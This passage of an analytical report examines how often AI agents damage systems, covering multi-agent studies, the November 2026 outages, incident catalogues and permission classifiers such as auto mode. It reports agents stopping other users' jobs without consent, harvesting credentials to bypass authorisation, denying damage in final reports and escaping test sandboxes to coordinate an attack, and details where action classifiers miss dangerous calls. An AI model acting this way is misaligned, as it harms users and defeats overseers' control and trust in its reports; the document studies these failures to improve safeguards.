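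Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and designed their tasks so that safety and cost conflicted. A team of agents that missed sepsis cases but saved money was still following one of its instructions, so the scores partly measure which goal the agents prioritized.

### One agent for each user

The agents in those teams at least worked for the same client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people but draw on the same resource. They built 77 scenarios to compare one agent acting for everybody, which they call a coordinator, with a team in which each user had an agent and the agents could message each other. These are the results for Claude Opus 5.

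| Shared resource | Measure | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

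In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

The failures differed by setting. In the computing-budget setting, many agents in large teams did nothing. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall.

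The personal assistants had a timing problem similar to the slow Enactor's. In at least 94% of completed team runs, someone had sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order, but only 47 to 67% of those runs had the message in that agent's context before it placed the order. When the researchers reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order while any message was unread, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. Allowing only a lead agent to place the order gave 47%.

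Assistants also passed on bad data. In 58% of the Opus 5 team runs, a separate instance of Opus 5 judged that the agent had made at least one unsupported claim about a person. Paliskara and colleagues did not check those judgements against human ones and do not say that the unsupported claims caused the poor results.

The coordinator has an advantage partly because it receives everyone's requests, but that cannot be the whole explanation in the clinic. Among the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed to book when the facts arrived over several calls, some agent eventually held all the relevant facts in 80% of cases. Instructions to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call raised the team's success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's. One false belief in a coordinator's context can also affect every user at once, a risk these tests did not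 measure.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, a run of failures hit Microsoft, US air traffic control, several banks, Apple, United Airlines and the National Security Agency. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that these were separate outages associated with maintenance and technical changes (ABC News, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). Many people had suspected a cyberattack or an out-of-control AI system, but Senator Mark Warner did not believe that rogue AI was responsible (Walsh, *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI...*, 2026). None of the explanations given so far involves an agent acting alone.

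In its incident report, Microsoft (2026) traced the failure of its email service on 12 November to a hidden Windows defect that made gateway servers unresponsive under heavy load. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. The servers would normally have coped with all three. The defect came from a software change that began rolling out in July and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*. Microsoft's test labs had missed it because they used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in a key gateway had stopped responding.

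The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide. A contractor replacing copper wires with fibre-optic lines had just installed a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas. The network then received about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, which disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the 22 regional control centres, according to the Associated Press' *FAA temporarily stops router installations connected to air travel stoppage* (2026). The attempts overwhelmed 25-year-old routers elsewhere in the network, Funk and Freking reported in *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (2026). The overload resembled the one at the imaginary shop, but its cause is less clear. The router's maker said the device had worked as the installer configured it, and the FAA had not determined the root cause by 17 November, according to ABC News' *FAA halts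 router installation following nationwide ground stop* (2026).

AI is linked mainly to the bank and NSA outages. AI models have been finding software flaws much faster, and companies are hurrying to install patches before attackers can exploit them. A spokesperson for Warner's team told Forlini (2026, *'A failure of implementation'*) that badly implemented patches were linked to both the NSA and banking outages. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress the same. Its headline goes further than the reporting, which attributes the outages to the rush to install patches.

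JPMorgan Chase publicly blamed only a "software bug". That does not rule out a faulty patch, since a patch can contain a bug, but Chase did not mention one. Apple cited an internal update without connecting it to security. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that United lost some applications used by its pilots, for 30 minutes, and that officials did not specify a cause for the NSA failure.

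### Does fast discovery overload testing?

Several experts concluded that AI finds flaws faster than people can test the repairs. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update fully. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. This staffing is strong evidence of a heavy workload, but weaker evidence that the workload caused a particular outage.

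The two outages with the most detailed explanations fit the theory poorly. Microsoft's defect came from a change made months earlier, and its tests missed the defect because the labs differed from production, a problem that more time alone would not have fixed. The FAA's contractor was replacing old wiring. The theory fits the banks and the NSA better, but the evidence for those cases is mostly second-hand. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything. Some of the executives who blamed the flood of patches also sell security or testing products.

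More patches can cause more outages even if testing stays just as good. If one patch in 500 causes an outage, a company that installs 100 a month will have an outage about every five months, while one that installs 1,000 will have about two a month. To show that its testing was overloaded, a company would need to find that the failure rate per patch had risen. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review became less common as output grew, but developers did not have to undo changes more often. I think overloaded testing is a plausible cause of some of the November outages, but it hasn't been proven for any of them.

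Steinhauer expects the disruption to pass once companies have fixed the accumulated flaws. He compares it with closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is inconvenient but better than a collapse.

### Staged rollout and isolation

In a staged rollout, engineers apply a change to perhaps 1% of servers, watch the result, then extend it to 10% and finally the rest. If the change is bad, most customers never encounter it. The shop's agent could have restarted one server and waited to see whether it became faster while the other nine served all the customers.

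A staged rollout has to include the conditions under which the change might fail. Microsoft's defect went undetected through three months of worldwide use because it appeared only under an unusual combination of heavy traffic and reduced capacity. A test at peak load on the newer machines could have exposed it, but a longer first stage might not have.

Changing a system in small stages also does little good if the changed part can affect everything else. Senate Democrats believed that the FAA's contractor had installed only about 400 of more than 3,600 new routers, yet officials linked the disruption of 17 control centres to a single router. Engineers therefore also need to isolate the parts of a system so that a failure in one cannot reach the others.

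Isolation limited the AWS outage in some places. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, and virtual servers that were already running kept running. But a defect made Redshift, a data-analysis service, depend on a system in Northern Virginia, so for about an hour and a half its customers could not run queries with certain credentials in any region. Engineers can find hidden connections like this one by deliberately cutting a link during a test. They cannot rely on a list of known connections for an agent, so the network and the agent's credentials have to block connections it should not use.

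Systems can also keep bad data from spreading. If the shop's website recorded a missing stock figure as "unknown" instead of zero, the purchasing program could wait for a real figure before ordering.

### Freezes and owners

A change freeze stops new changes while engineers work out what has gone wrong. The FAA paused installation of the new routers and disabled those already in place, and AWS switched off its DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the race condition. AWS also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove when health checks fail. A freeze should cover agents that make repairs, because engineers cannot tell whether their own fix has worked if an agent is changing the same system. Freezing security patches is riskier because each day of delay leaves a known flaw open, and attackers can use AI to find it.

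Every shared resource also needs one owner to decide between competing requests. In the shop, agents could ask the owner of the stock service for a restart instead of doing it themselves, and the owner could refuse a second restart while the first was still taking effect. The owner might be a person, an agent or an ordinary program, but it needs up-to-date information as well as authority. Giving a lead assistant the sole right to place orders barely helped, since it could still commit before reading its messages.

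When agents belong to different companies, there may be nobody who can appoint an owner. The service they share then has to enforce the order of work, for instance by rejecting any change based on an out-of-date copy of the data. If DynamoDB's address system had made that check at the moment of each write, it would have rejected the slow Enactor's old plan.

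## How often agents cause damage, and whether the risk is new

There is no reliable figure for how often AI agents damage the systems they work on. Researchers have instead collected incidents from news stories, security disclosures and users' complaints. These collections show fairly well what goes wrong, but a company deciding whether to use an agent also needs to know how likely the damage is, and whether an engineer or an ordinary script would be safer.

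### What the incident collections contain

Wang, Alam and colleagues collected and reconstructed their incidents with ROGUE-AI, a system of AI agents that each do one job. Some of the agents searched the web and found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Another agent compared each incident with the most detailed source it could open, such as the company's own investigation. It confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after a correction, while two conflicted with their sources. In one of the two, a headline reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

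The researchers kept 199 verified incidents in which the agent's own choice of action led to the harm. Only 72 of these caused harm in the wild, meaning outside a test or demonstration. Another 89 were attacks demonstrated on real products, 28 came from AI vendors' evaluations, and 10 came from reports on attack campaigns. Prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an agent reads, was used in 76 of the 89 demonstrated attacks but only two of the 72 incidents in the wild. Of those 72 incidents, 62 involved no attacker.

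Data loss was the most common harm in real-world incidents, with 32 cases. The agent acted on the wrong target in 23 of the 72 incidents. In 21, the cause was "unchecked authority", meaning that the agent took a high-impact action that a human process would have limited or required someone to confirm. Language models assigned these causes. When one of them labelled the 72 incidents again without seeing the earlier labels, it chose the same cause for 55, so the split between causes is approximate.

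*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examined 16,586 issues that users had posted on GitHub about 13 AI models and coding tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary work. The agent broke an instruction or constraint in 221 of these failures, destroyed something irreversibly in 134 and bypassed an access control in 100, though some fell into more than one category. Users lost data in 170, and the reviewers rated 326 as high or critical in severity.

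Some of these failures caused damage slowly. One developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset (35 megabytes). The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, and the developer noticed six months later, when a $2,400 bill arrived.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source for *The Agent Incident Registry*, from security advisories to court records, and merged 602 candidates into 487 records. In 184 of these, a real party suffered a real consequence. The registry also covers robots without generative AI, attacks on AI systems, and cases where a person acted on an AI's output. A generative system took the action itself in 336 records, 81 of which involved real harm. The researchers disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

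| Collection | What it counts | Total | Real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROGUE-AI catalogue | Verified public incidents caused by an agent's choice | 199 | 72 |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Confirmed failures from GitHub complaints | 547 | No separate count; 170 involved data loss |
| Agent Incident Registry | Public disclosures involving agents | 487 | 184, of which 81 came from a generative system's own action |

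These totals cannot be added, because the same event may appear in more than one collection. No collection is complete, either. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two general repositories of AI incidents. One had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both.

The overlap between the two repositories suggests a total of about 53 incidents (20 × 16 / 6), although together they list only 30. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. The method assumes that an incident in one repository is no more likely than any other to appear in the second. Both repositories probably favour famous cases, which would make 53 too low. But one may leave "agent" out of its title for an incident that the other labels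 that way, which would make 53 too high. The method also cannot count incidents that companies never disclosed, a limit that Kumar and colleagues also point out for duplicates in their own sources.

### Why the counts do not give a rate

To calculate how often agents cause damage, we need to know how many tasks they carried out, including those that went well. None of the collections includes that number. Suppose newspapers report 20 databases deleted by agents in a year. The table shows the chance of a deletion per task for different numbers of tasks in which an agent could have deleted a database.

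| Tasks in the year | If every deletion reached the news | If one in 50 did |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 100,000 |

A company that runs 1,000 such tasks a year could expect 100 deletions a year under the worst of these assumptions and one every 5,000 years under the best, even though both estimates use the same 20 news reports.

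The growth in incidents is equally hard to interpret. The ROGUE-AI catalogue lists 13 incidents without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from the first ten months of 2026, roughly a sevenfold increase in the yearly pace. If companies gave agents more than seven times as much work, the risk per task fell. That is possible, since Anthropic reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Journalists and researchers may also have been looking harder for incidents.

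Public reports can miss changes in how often systems fail, as data on ordinary outages show. Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres, counted 118 publicly reported outages in 2020 and 122 in 2025. Over the same period, the share of data-centre operators who said they had had an impactful outage in the previous three years fell from 74% to 50%, according to *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026). Uptime itself rates the accuracy of public reports as "poor".

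Disclosure is also selective. People rarely write up cases where a safeguard worked. GitHub complaints lean towards severe and visible failures, and probably leave out much of what happens inside large companies. Papers also tend to repeat the famous cases. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a customer, during a freeze on changes. All four papers on incident collections discussed here describe this deletion, so a reader could easily mistake it for four separate incidents.

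A single active researcher can also shift the measured share of records with real harm. One independent researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 registry records in which a generative system acted. Excluding that site raises the share from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

Kumar and colleagues give an example of how such shares mislead. Among those 336 records, fully autonomous agents did real harm in 54% of cases and assistants in only 8%. But 76 of the 83 records about assistants came from researchers demonstrating or reporting a weakness, usually before anyone was hurt. When Kumar and colleagues used the full registry and gave each level of autonomy the same mix of disclosure types, the share of cases with real harm ranged only from 34% to 45% and did not rise steadily with autonomy. Some of the groups contained just one or two records, so the registry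 is not enough to determine whether autonomy increases harm.

Al Hasan and Biswas sometimes claim more than their data support. They write that the risk of catastrophic failure grows directly with autonomy, and they base this partly on the fact that bug fixing and configuration account for over 65% of their incidents. But these may be the tasks people give agents most often, and they acknowledge elsewhere that they cannot estimate the chance of failure per task.

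### Partial measurements

About 8,000 of the 998,481 tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, and one of the riskier groups consisted of agents deploying fixes to production web applications. But Anthropic did not record whether any of the calls did damage, and it suspects that many of the riskiest ones were tests. Dividing the number of known incidents by the number of calls would not give a meaningful damage rate either, because the incidents come from many providers and a different period.

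Vendors' figures can be mistaken for the rate at which agents cause damage in general use. Anthropic reports serious unintended harm in 6.3% of manually approved Claude Code sessions and 2.4% of automatically checked ones, but it counted only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Surveys by companies that sell security or governance products can also mislead. If a survey asks whether a company has ever had an "agent incident", the share answering yes will rise as companies run more agents, even if each agent becomes safer. That share also depends on how the survey defines an incident, and the seller has a reason to prefer a broad definition.

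Laboratory tests do count every attempt. The chance of damage in a task can be written as

chance of damage = chance that the task contains a hazard × chance that the agent triggers it.

In the rebuilt incidents, five current models caused the damage in 18 to 33% of sessions when the hazard was present. How often agents cause damage overall also depends on how common such hazards are in real tasks, which the incidents don't measure. If agents trigger a hazard 25% of the time and one task in 100 contains one, they cause damage in one task in 400, but the rate falls to one in 400,000 if only one task in 100,000 contains one. The incidents also came from reports of agents that had failed, so their hazards are probably harder to avoid than typical ones.

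The second factor seems to be falling. On 63 of the rebuilds, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did damage in 12% of sessions, compared with 15 to 35% for the five earlier models. In another 23, including one based on a $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer, only older or weaker models did damage. Wang, Alam and colleagues ran two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, unattended through ten rebuilds of destructive incidents. Both agents did damage in the same single rebuild, and did so every time. In that rebuild, the agent copied files that were only placeholders for photos stored in Apple's iCloud, checked the copies, found no problem, and then deleted the originals.

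Rates of misbehaviour are much higher in broader tests because these include milder problems, such as unwanted test scripts, which few companies would call damage. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks and created unrequested scripts in up to 79% of runs on system tasks.

### The case that nothing is new

People were deleting databases by mistake long before agents existed. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a Railway customer deleted the wrong volume through the same API operation. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million to ordinary trading software, and the long AWS outage of October 2025 began with conventional automation. On this view, the underlying problem is weak access controls, which agents merely expose in another way. Amazon took a similar position when it attributed the Kiro outage to a misconfigured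 role.

In a survey from early 2026 reported by Donnellan and colleagues, 92% of respondents said that human error had contributed at least slightly to significant outages at their organisation, and roughly three in ten called it a major contributor. The most common problem, named by 59%, was staff failing to follow procedures. Human error has historically played some part in two-thirds to four-fifths of major outages. Uptime gives ten examples of severe outages in 2025, with causes including ransomware, fires and configuration errors, but does not attribute any of them to an AI agent. One was an 11-hour interruption to financial trading that began with a procedural error during cooling system maintenance.

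This baseline is weaker than it looks because it gives the share of outages that involve human error without showing how often human actions go wrong. People design, configure or maintain nearly everything in a data centre, so they would contribute to nearly every outage even if they seldom made mistakes. Like the agent figures, the baseline leaves out the total number of actions. Human error and agent error also overlap. If an engineer gives an agent too much access and the agent deletes a database, a survey respondent could reasonably record that as human error.

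The rebuilt incidents provide better support for the sceptics. Differences between rebuilds explained 75% of the variation in how often agents did damage, while differences between models explained only 2%, so the conditions in which an agent works evidently matter a great deal. Familiar limits on tools, such as narrower credentials and spending caps, cut the share of sessions with damage to between 2 and 5%, although reworded attacks got past some of them. If access control prevents most of the harm, it is fair to call weak access control the cause.

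But it may not be the whole cause. The researchers compared five models only with one another, and models that behave alike may still behave differently from an engineer. A narrower credential would prevent damage by almost anyone, careful or careless, so its success is little evidence of how careful agents are.

### What may be different about agents

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) make the opposing case in terms of testing in *The CASE Framework*. They argue that approving a conventional program amounts to approving its behaviour, but approving an agent does not, because an agent chooses its actions as it works. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it overstates how predictable conventional automation is, since nobody at Knight or AWS had foreseen what their fixed programs would do.

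The narrower claim that agents take actions nobody specified in advance is well supported, because agents choose their actions as they run. This distinguishes them from scripts but not from people, who also improvise routinely.

There is also good evidence that agents use credentials they find. The PocketOS agent did so, and in one of the GitHub complaints an agent facing an authorisation error searched the developer's machine, extracted secrets from a settings file and sent them in a web request. In September 2026 the Australian government began investigating how an OpenAI agent had accessed government health portals. In a controlled test that recreated the incident, five models used a browser's saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of 30 control sessions. Agents sometimes ask for access instead. When Anthropic examined why Claude Code stopped work of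 its own accord, 12% of the stops were to ask for missing credentials or access. An engineer in a hurry might also borrow a colleague's token, and none of this evidence compares agents with engineers.

Evidence that agents press on after something goes wrong is more mixed. Al Hasan and Biswas found that when agents in their incidents could not complete a task, they often made unauthorised changes or claimed success, and concluded that agents rarely fail safely. But users seldom complain on GitHub about an agent that stops and asks for help, so the sample would look this way even if most agents stopped. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, though whether it paused at the right moments is unknown. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a laboratory test of how eight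 models respond when something blocks their work, found very large differences between them, so a general statement about agents may not be very useful here.

Agents often fail to report their own mistakes accurately. In the rebuilt incidents, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the damage in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. This can lengthen the exposure window, because a person who reads that everything went well has little reason to check for damage.

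If an agent makes mistakes as often per task as an engineer but completes twenty times as many tasks, it causes twenty times as many accidents. Copies of an agent may also all make the same mistake, while a thousand engineers would make different ones. In 18 of the 108 rebuilds, all five models did the damage at least once, and in 51 none of them did, so even models from different vendors largely shared the same weaknesses.

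In the most unusual incident in the ROGUE-AI catalogue, hundreds of AI agents joined an attack that nobody had directed them to make. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes that were supposed to be isolated. Some agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat and found a route to one another through an internal software repository. One of them opened a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

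Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt the first step with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed. Of those 35, 11 posted requests for their key when the configuration listed a message board, but none of the 70 agents posted anything when it listed a read-only copy instead. In a separate run with a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. A script or an overworked engineer probably would not fail in this way. Still, OpenAI had told these agents to attack software, and the rebuild did not include the escape from the sandbox, so the incident is weak evidence about how an agent that updates customer records would behave.

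### A comparison that would settle it

The two sides are partly arguing about different quantities. An agent can be no more dangerous than a person per task, as sceptics claim, and still cause more accidents per day, as their opponents claim. The per-task claim remains untested. Amazon said it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools, but that means little without measured error rates for work done with and without them.

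A fair test would randomly assign jobs from the same set to agents and engineers with the same permissions, and would include scripts for jobs that could be scripted in advance. Researchers would count every job, including the uneventful ones, and inspect the systems afterwards instead of relying on the agent's or engineer's account. They would also record how serious any damage was and how long it took someone to notice it.

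This test would require an impractical number of ordinary jobs. Suppose engineers cause damage in one job in 1,000 and agents in two in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 23,500 jobs from each group. They would need far fewer if they planted hazards in a copy of the production system. If engineers triggered a planted hazard 12.5% of the time and agents 25%, about 150 jobs from each group would be enough. The ROGUE-AI rebuilds could be a starting point, since engineers can work through most of them too.

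Tests with planted hazards would show whether agents or engineers handle danger better, but companies would need their own logs to find out how often the danger arises. Those logs would have to record near misses and harmless jobs as well as accidents, and whether a person, a script or an agent made each change. The researchers could then repeat the comparison with narrower permissions. If agents and engineers did equal damage per job at every level of access, the sceptics would be right to blame access control. If agents did more damage with identical permissions, or reached systems that engineers left alone, fixing access control would still help, but the agents' judgement would be part of the problem.

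## Checking actions before they run: human approval, rules and classifiers

The harness can hold a model's tool call until a person, a fixed rule or a second model approves or refuses it. For an action that does all its damage at once, like the volume deletion at PocketOS, this check may be the last chance to prevent that damage.

### People approve almost everything

In manual approval, the harness displays a command and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. Anthropic tested how well people do this and published the results in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of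 the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran either way.

Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode uses an action classifier, a model that checks each proposed tool call and allows or blocks it before it runs. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Testers caught just six of the 116 it missed, so using both checks would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

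Testers also did worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline, known as approval fatigue, explains only part of the problem, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

Another likely reason is that a prompt shows the command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Alexey Grigorev had a similar problem when he let his agent run "terraform destroy", because the command didn't show that the course database was among the things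 it would delete.

The experiment has important limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, and an engineer whose own production database is at risk may review prompts more carefully. Anthropic sells the product that performed best. Nobody asked the testers to review each prompt carefully, so the study measures how people typically click through prompts, not how well a careful reviewer can do. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

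Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people reject only 3% of Claude Code's individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents before starting a task. These figures are not directly comparable, since most single commands are harmless and deserve approval, while a user may reject a safe plan because they want a different design. Still, people evidently do object when asked about the task as a whole, which they understand, rather than about one line of shell code.

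Some independent evidence suggests that reviewers approve agents' work more readily over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers' approval rate for agent-written pull requests rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of their reviewing experience. The pull requests did not get smaller, and approval of human-written ones fell over the same period. Reviewers may have become less careful, or they may have learned that the agents' work was usually good. Approval rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so carelessness is probably part of the reason.

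Tired users also tend to remove the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules were very broad, such as one allowing anything run with Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A classifier therefore often checks actions that nobody was reviewing before.

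### How auto mode decides

Suppose the online shop's agent is in auto mode when it investigates the failed deployment. Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation describes a fixed order of steps for checking each action, and the first step that applies usually decides the outcome.

Fixed rules, which apply first, let the user or the company list actions that the agent may always take, may never take, or must ask about. Claude Code suspends the broadest "always allow" rules while auto mode is on, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the classifier.

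Next come reading files and editing them inside the project folder, which need no review except for a few protected files. The agent can read the deployment log and correct a setting in the shop's code without waiting. Anthropic exempts these edits because people can inspect them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code.

Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including the command to delete "exports-old". The classifier starts with a quick check, in which the model outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. The few that are flagged get a slower second check, in which the model reasons through the same material before deciding.

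In both checks, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a bad action, or the output of earlier tools, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. Anthropic found that adding this material also made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Without it, though, the classifier lacks some facts. If the agent cancels job 123, for example, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked that number up or invented it.

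Under the classifier's instructions, anything the agent chooses to do on its own is unauthorised until the user approves it, and a question such as "can we fix this?" is not an order. The default list of actions to block now includes production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage and "terraform destroy". It also includes irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The classifier should therefore block the deletion in the shop, since the engineer asked for a working deployment and never mentioned the folder.

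When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told and continues the task, with instructions to find a safer way and not to attempt the same thing by another route. It might enlarge the disk, or ask the engineer about the folder. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the manual prompts return. If the agent is running unattended, nobody can answer a prompt, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of the task.

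### What the error rates mean in practice

Anthropic published its first results for auto mode in March 2026. It measured the share of harmless actions blocked (the false-positive rate) on 10,000 tool calls by its employees, and the share of dangerous actions let through (the false-negative rate) on 52 overeager actions from real sessions.

The effect of these rates on a company depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them are dangerous.

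| Check | False-negative rate | Dangerous actions let through (of 10) | False-positive rate | Harmless actions blocked (of 9,990) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 6.6% | 0.7 | 8.5% | 849 |
| Quick check, then reasoned check | 17% | 1.7 | 0.4% | 40 |

The reasoned check avoids about 800 needless blocks but lets through one more dangerous action. The full system still blocks about 48 actions, of which only about eight are dangerous. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, only about one block in 49 would be correct. An engineer who reviews the blocked actions and finds mostly harmless ones may start overriding the classifier as casually as the testers clicked "approve".

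After a needless block, the agent usually only has to try again, while a missed deletion can destroy a company's database, so 40 needless blocks may be acceptable if they come with stopping eight dangerous actions. But the number of misses grows with use. At the same rates, if a company's agents took a million actions, 1,000 would be dangerous and about 170 of those would get through.

The 17% is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30%. Those cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to spot too.

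In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might overwrite the code's shared history. The classifier identified the overwriting as destructive but treated the user's vague phrase as permission for it. Anthropic said it had tried rewording the classifier's instructions but had found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

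Anthropic later compared flagged sessions from May and June 2026 and found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of the auto mode ones. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, counted as serious.

The difference is large, but users chose their own mode. If many engineers turn auto mode off for production work, as Chad Kunsman at Gusto does, the manual group would contain the riskiest work and therefore more serious harm, even if both checks were equally good. The comparison supports the experiment's finding that users' ordinary approval clicks are a weak safeguard, but it cannot show how much of the gap is due to the classifier.

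OpenAI's classifier reviews fewer actions. The company's coding agent, Codex, runs most commands in a sandbox with limited access to files and no network, and a separate agent reviews only requests to go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have required the user to review the other 720. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

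OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions in a test on invented cases. That is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but the two tests used different cases, so the figures don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better. The rate also applies only to requests that reach the reviewer, so an agent can still damage files that the sandbox allows it to change.

### An independent test with far more misses

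*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests of the kind an operations engineer might make. The agent had to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart unhealthy services or remove stored files. The user's general aim was always clear, but the exact targets often were not. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" for a range of tickets when some jobs in that range belonged to a colleague.

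The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them affected a target outside the permitted set. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a false-negative rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 19.8% of the permitted actions. Overall, auto mode only slightly increased the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 29.7% with no checks to 32.8%.

Part of the gap between the 81% false-negative rate and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that the classifier never reviewed. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check. That policy makes sense for source code, but the files in this test held live records, such as the list of running jobs. Among the 160 actions that the classifier reviewed, the false-negative rate was still 70.3%.

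The tasks explain more of the difference. Anthropic collected actions that had gone wrong during ordinary work and that a person had noticed. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, often with nearly identical names. They stress that their result does not contradict Anthropic's, because the two figures describe different work. If a company's ten dangerous actions were all this ambiguous, a classifier with a 70% miss rate would let through seven of them instead of 1.7.

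The labels differ as well. Someone who knew the situation had judged Anthropic's cases dangerous. Ji and colleagues used a fixed policy that permitted an action only if its target had the right ticket number, owner and environment. A model applied this policy to each action, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues describe the policy as a mechanical reading of each request, but a later study disputes this.

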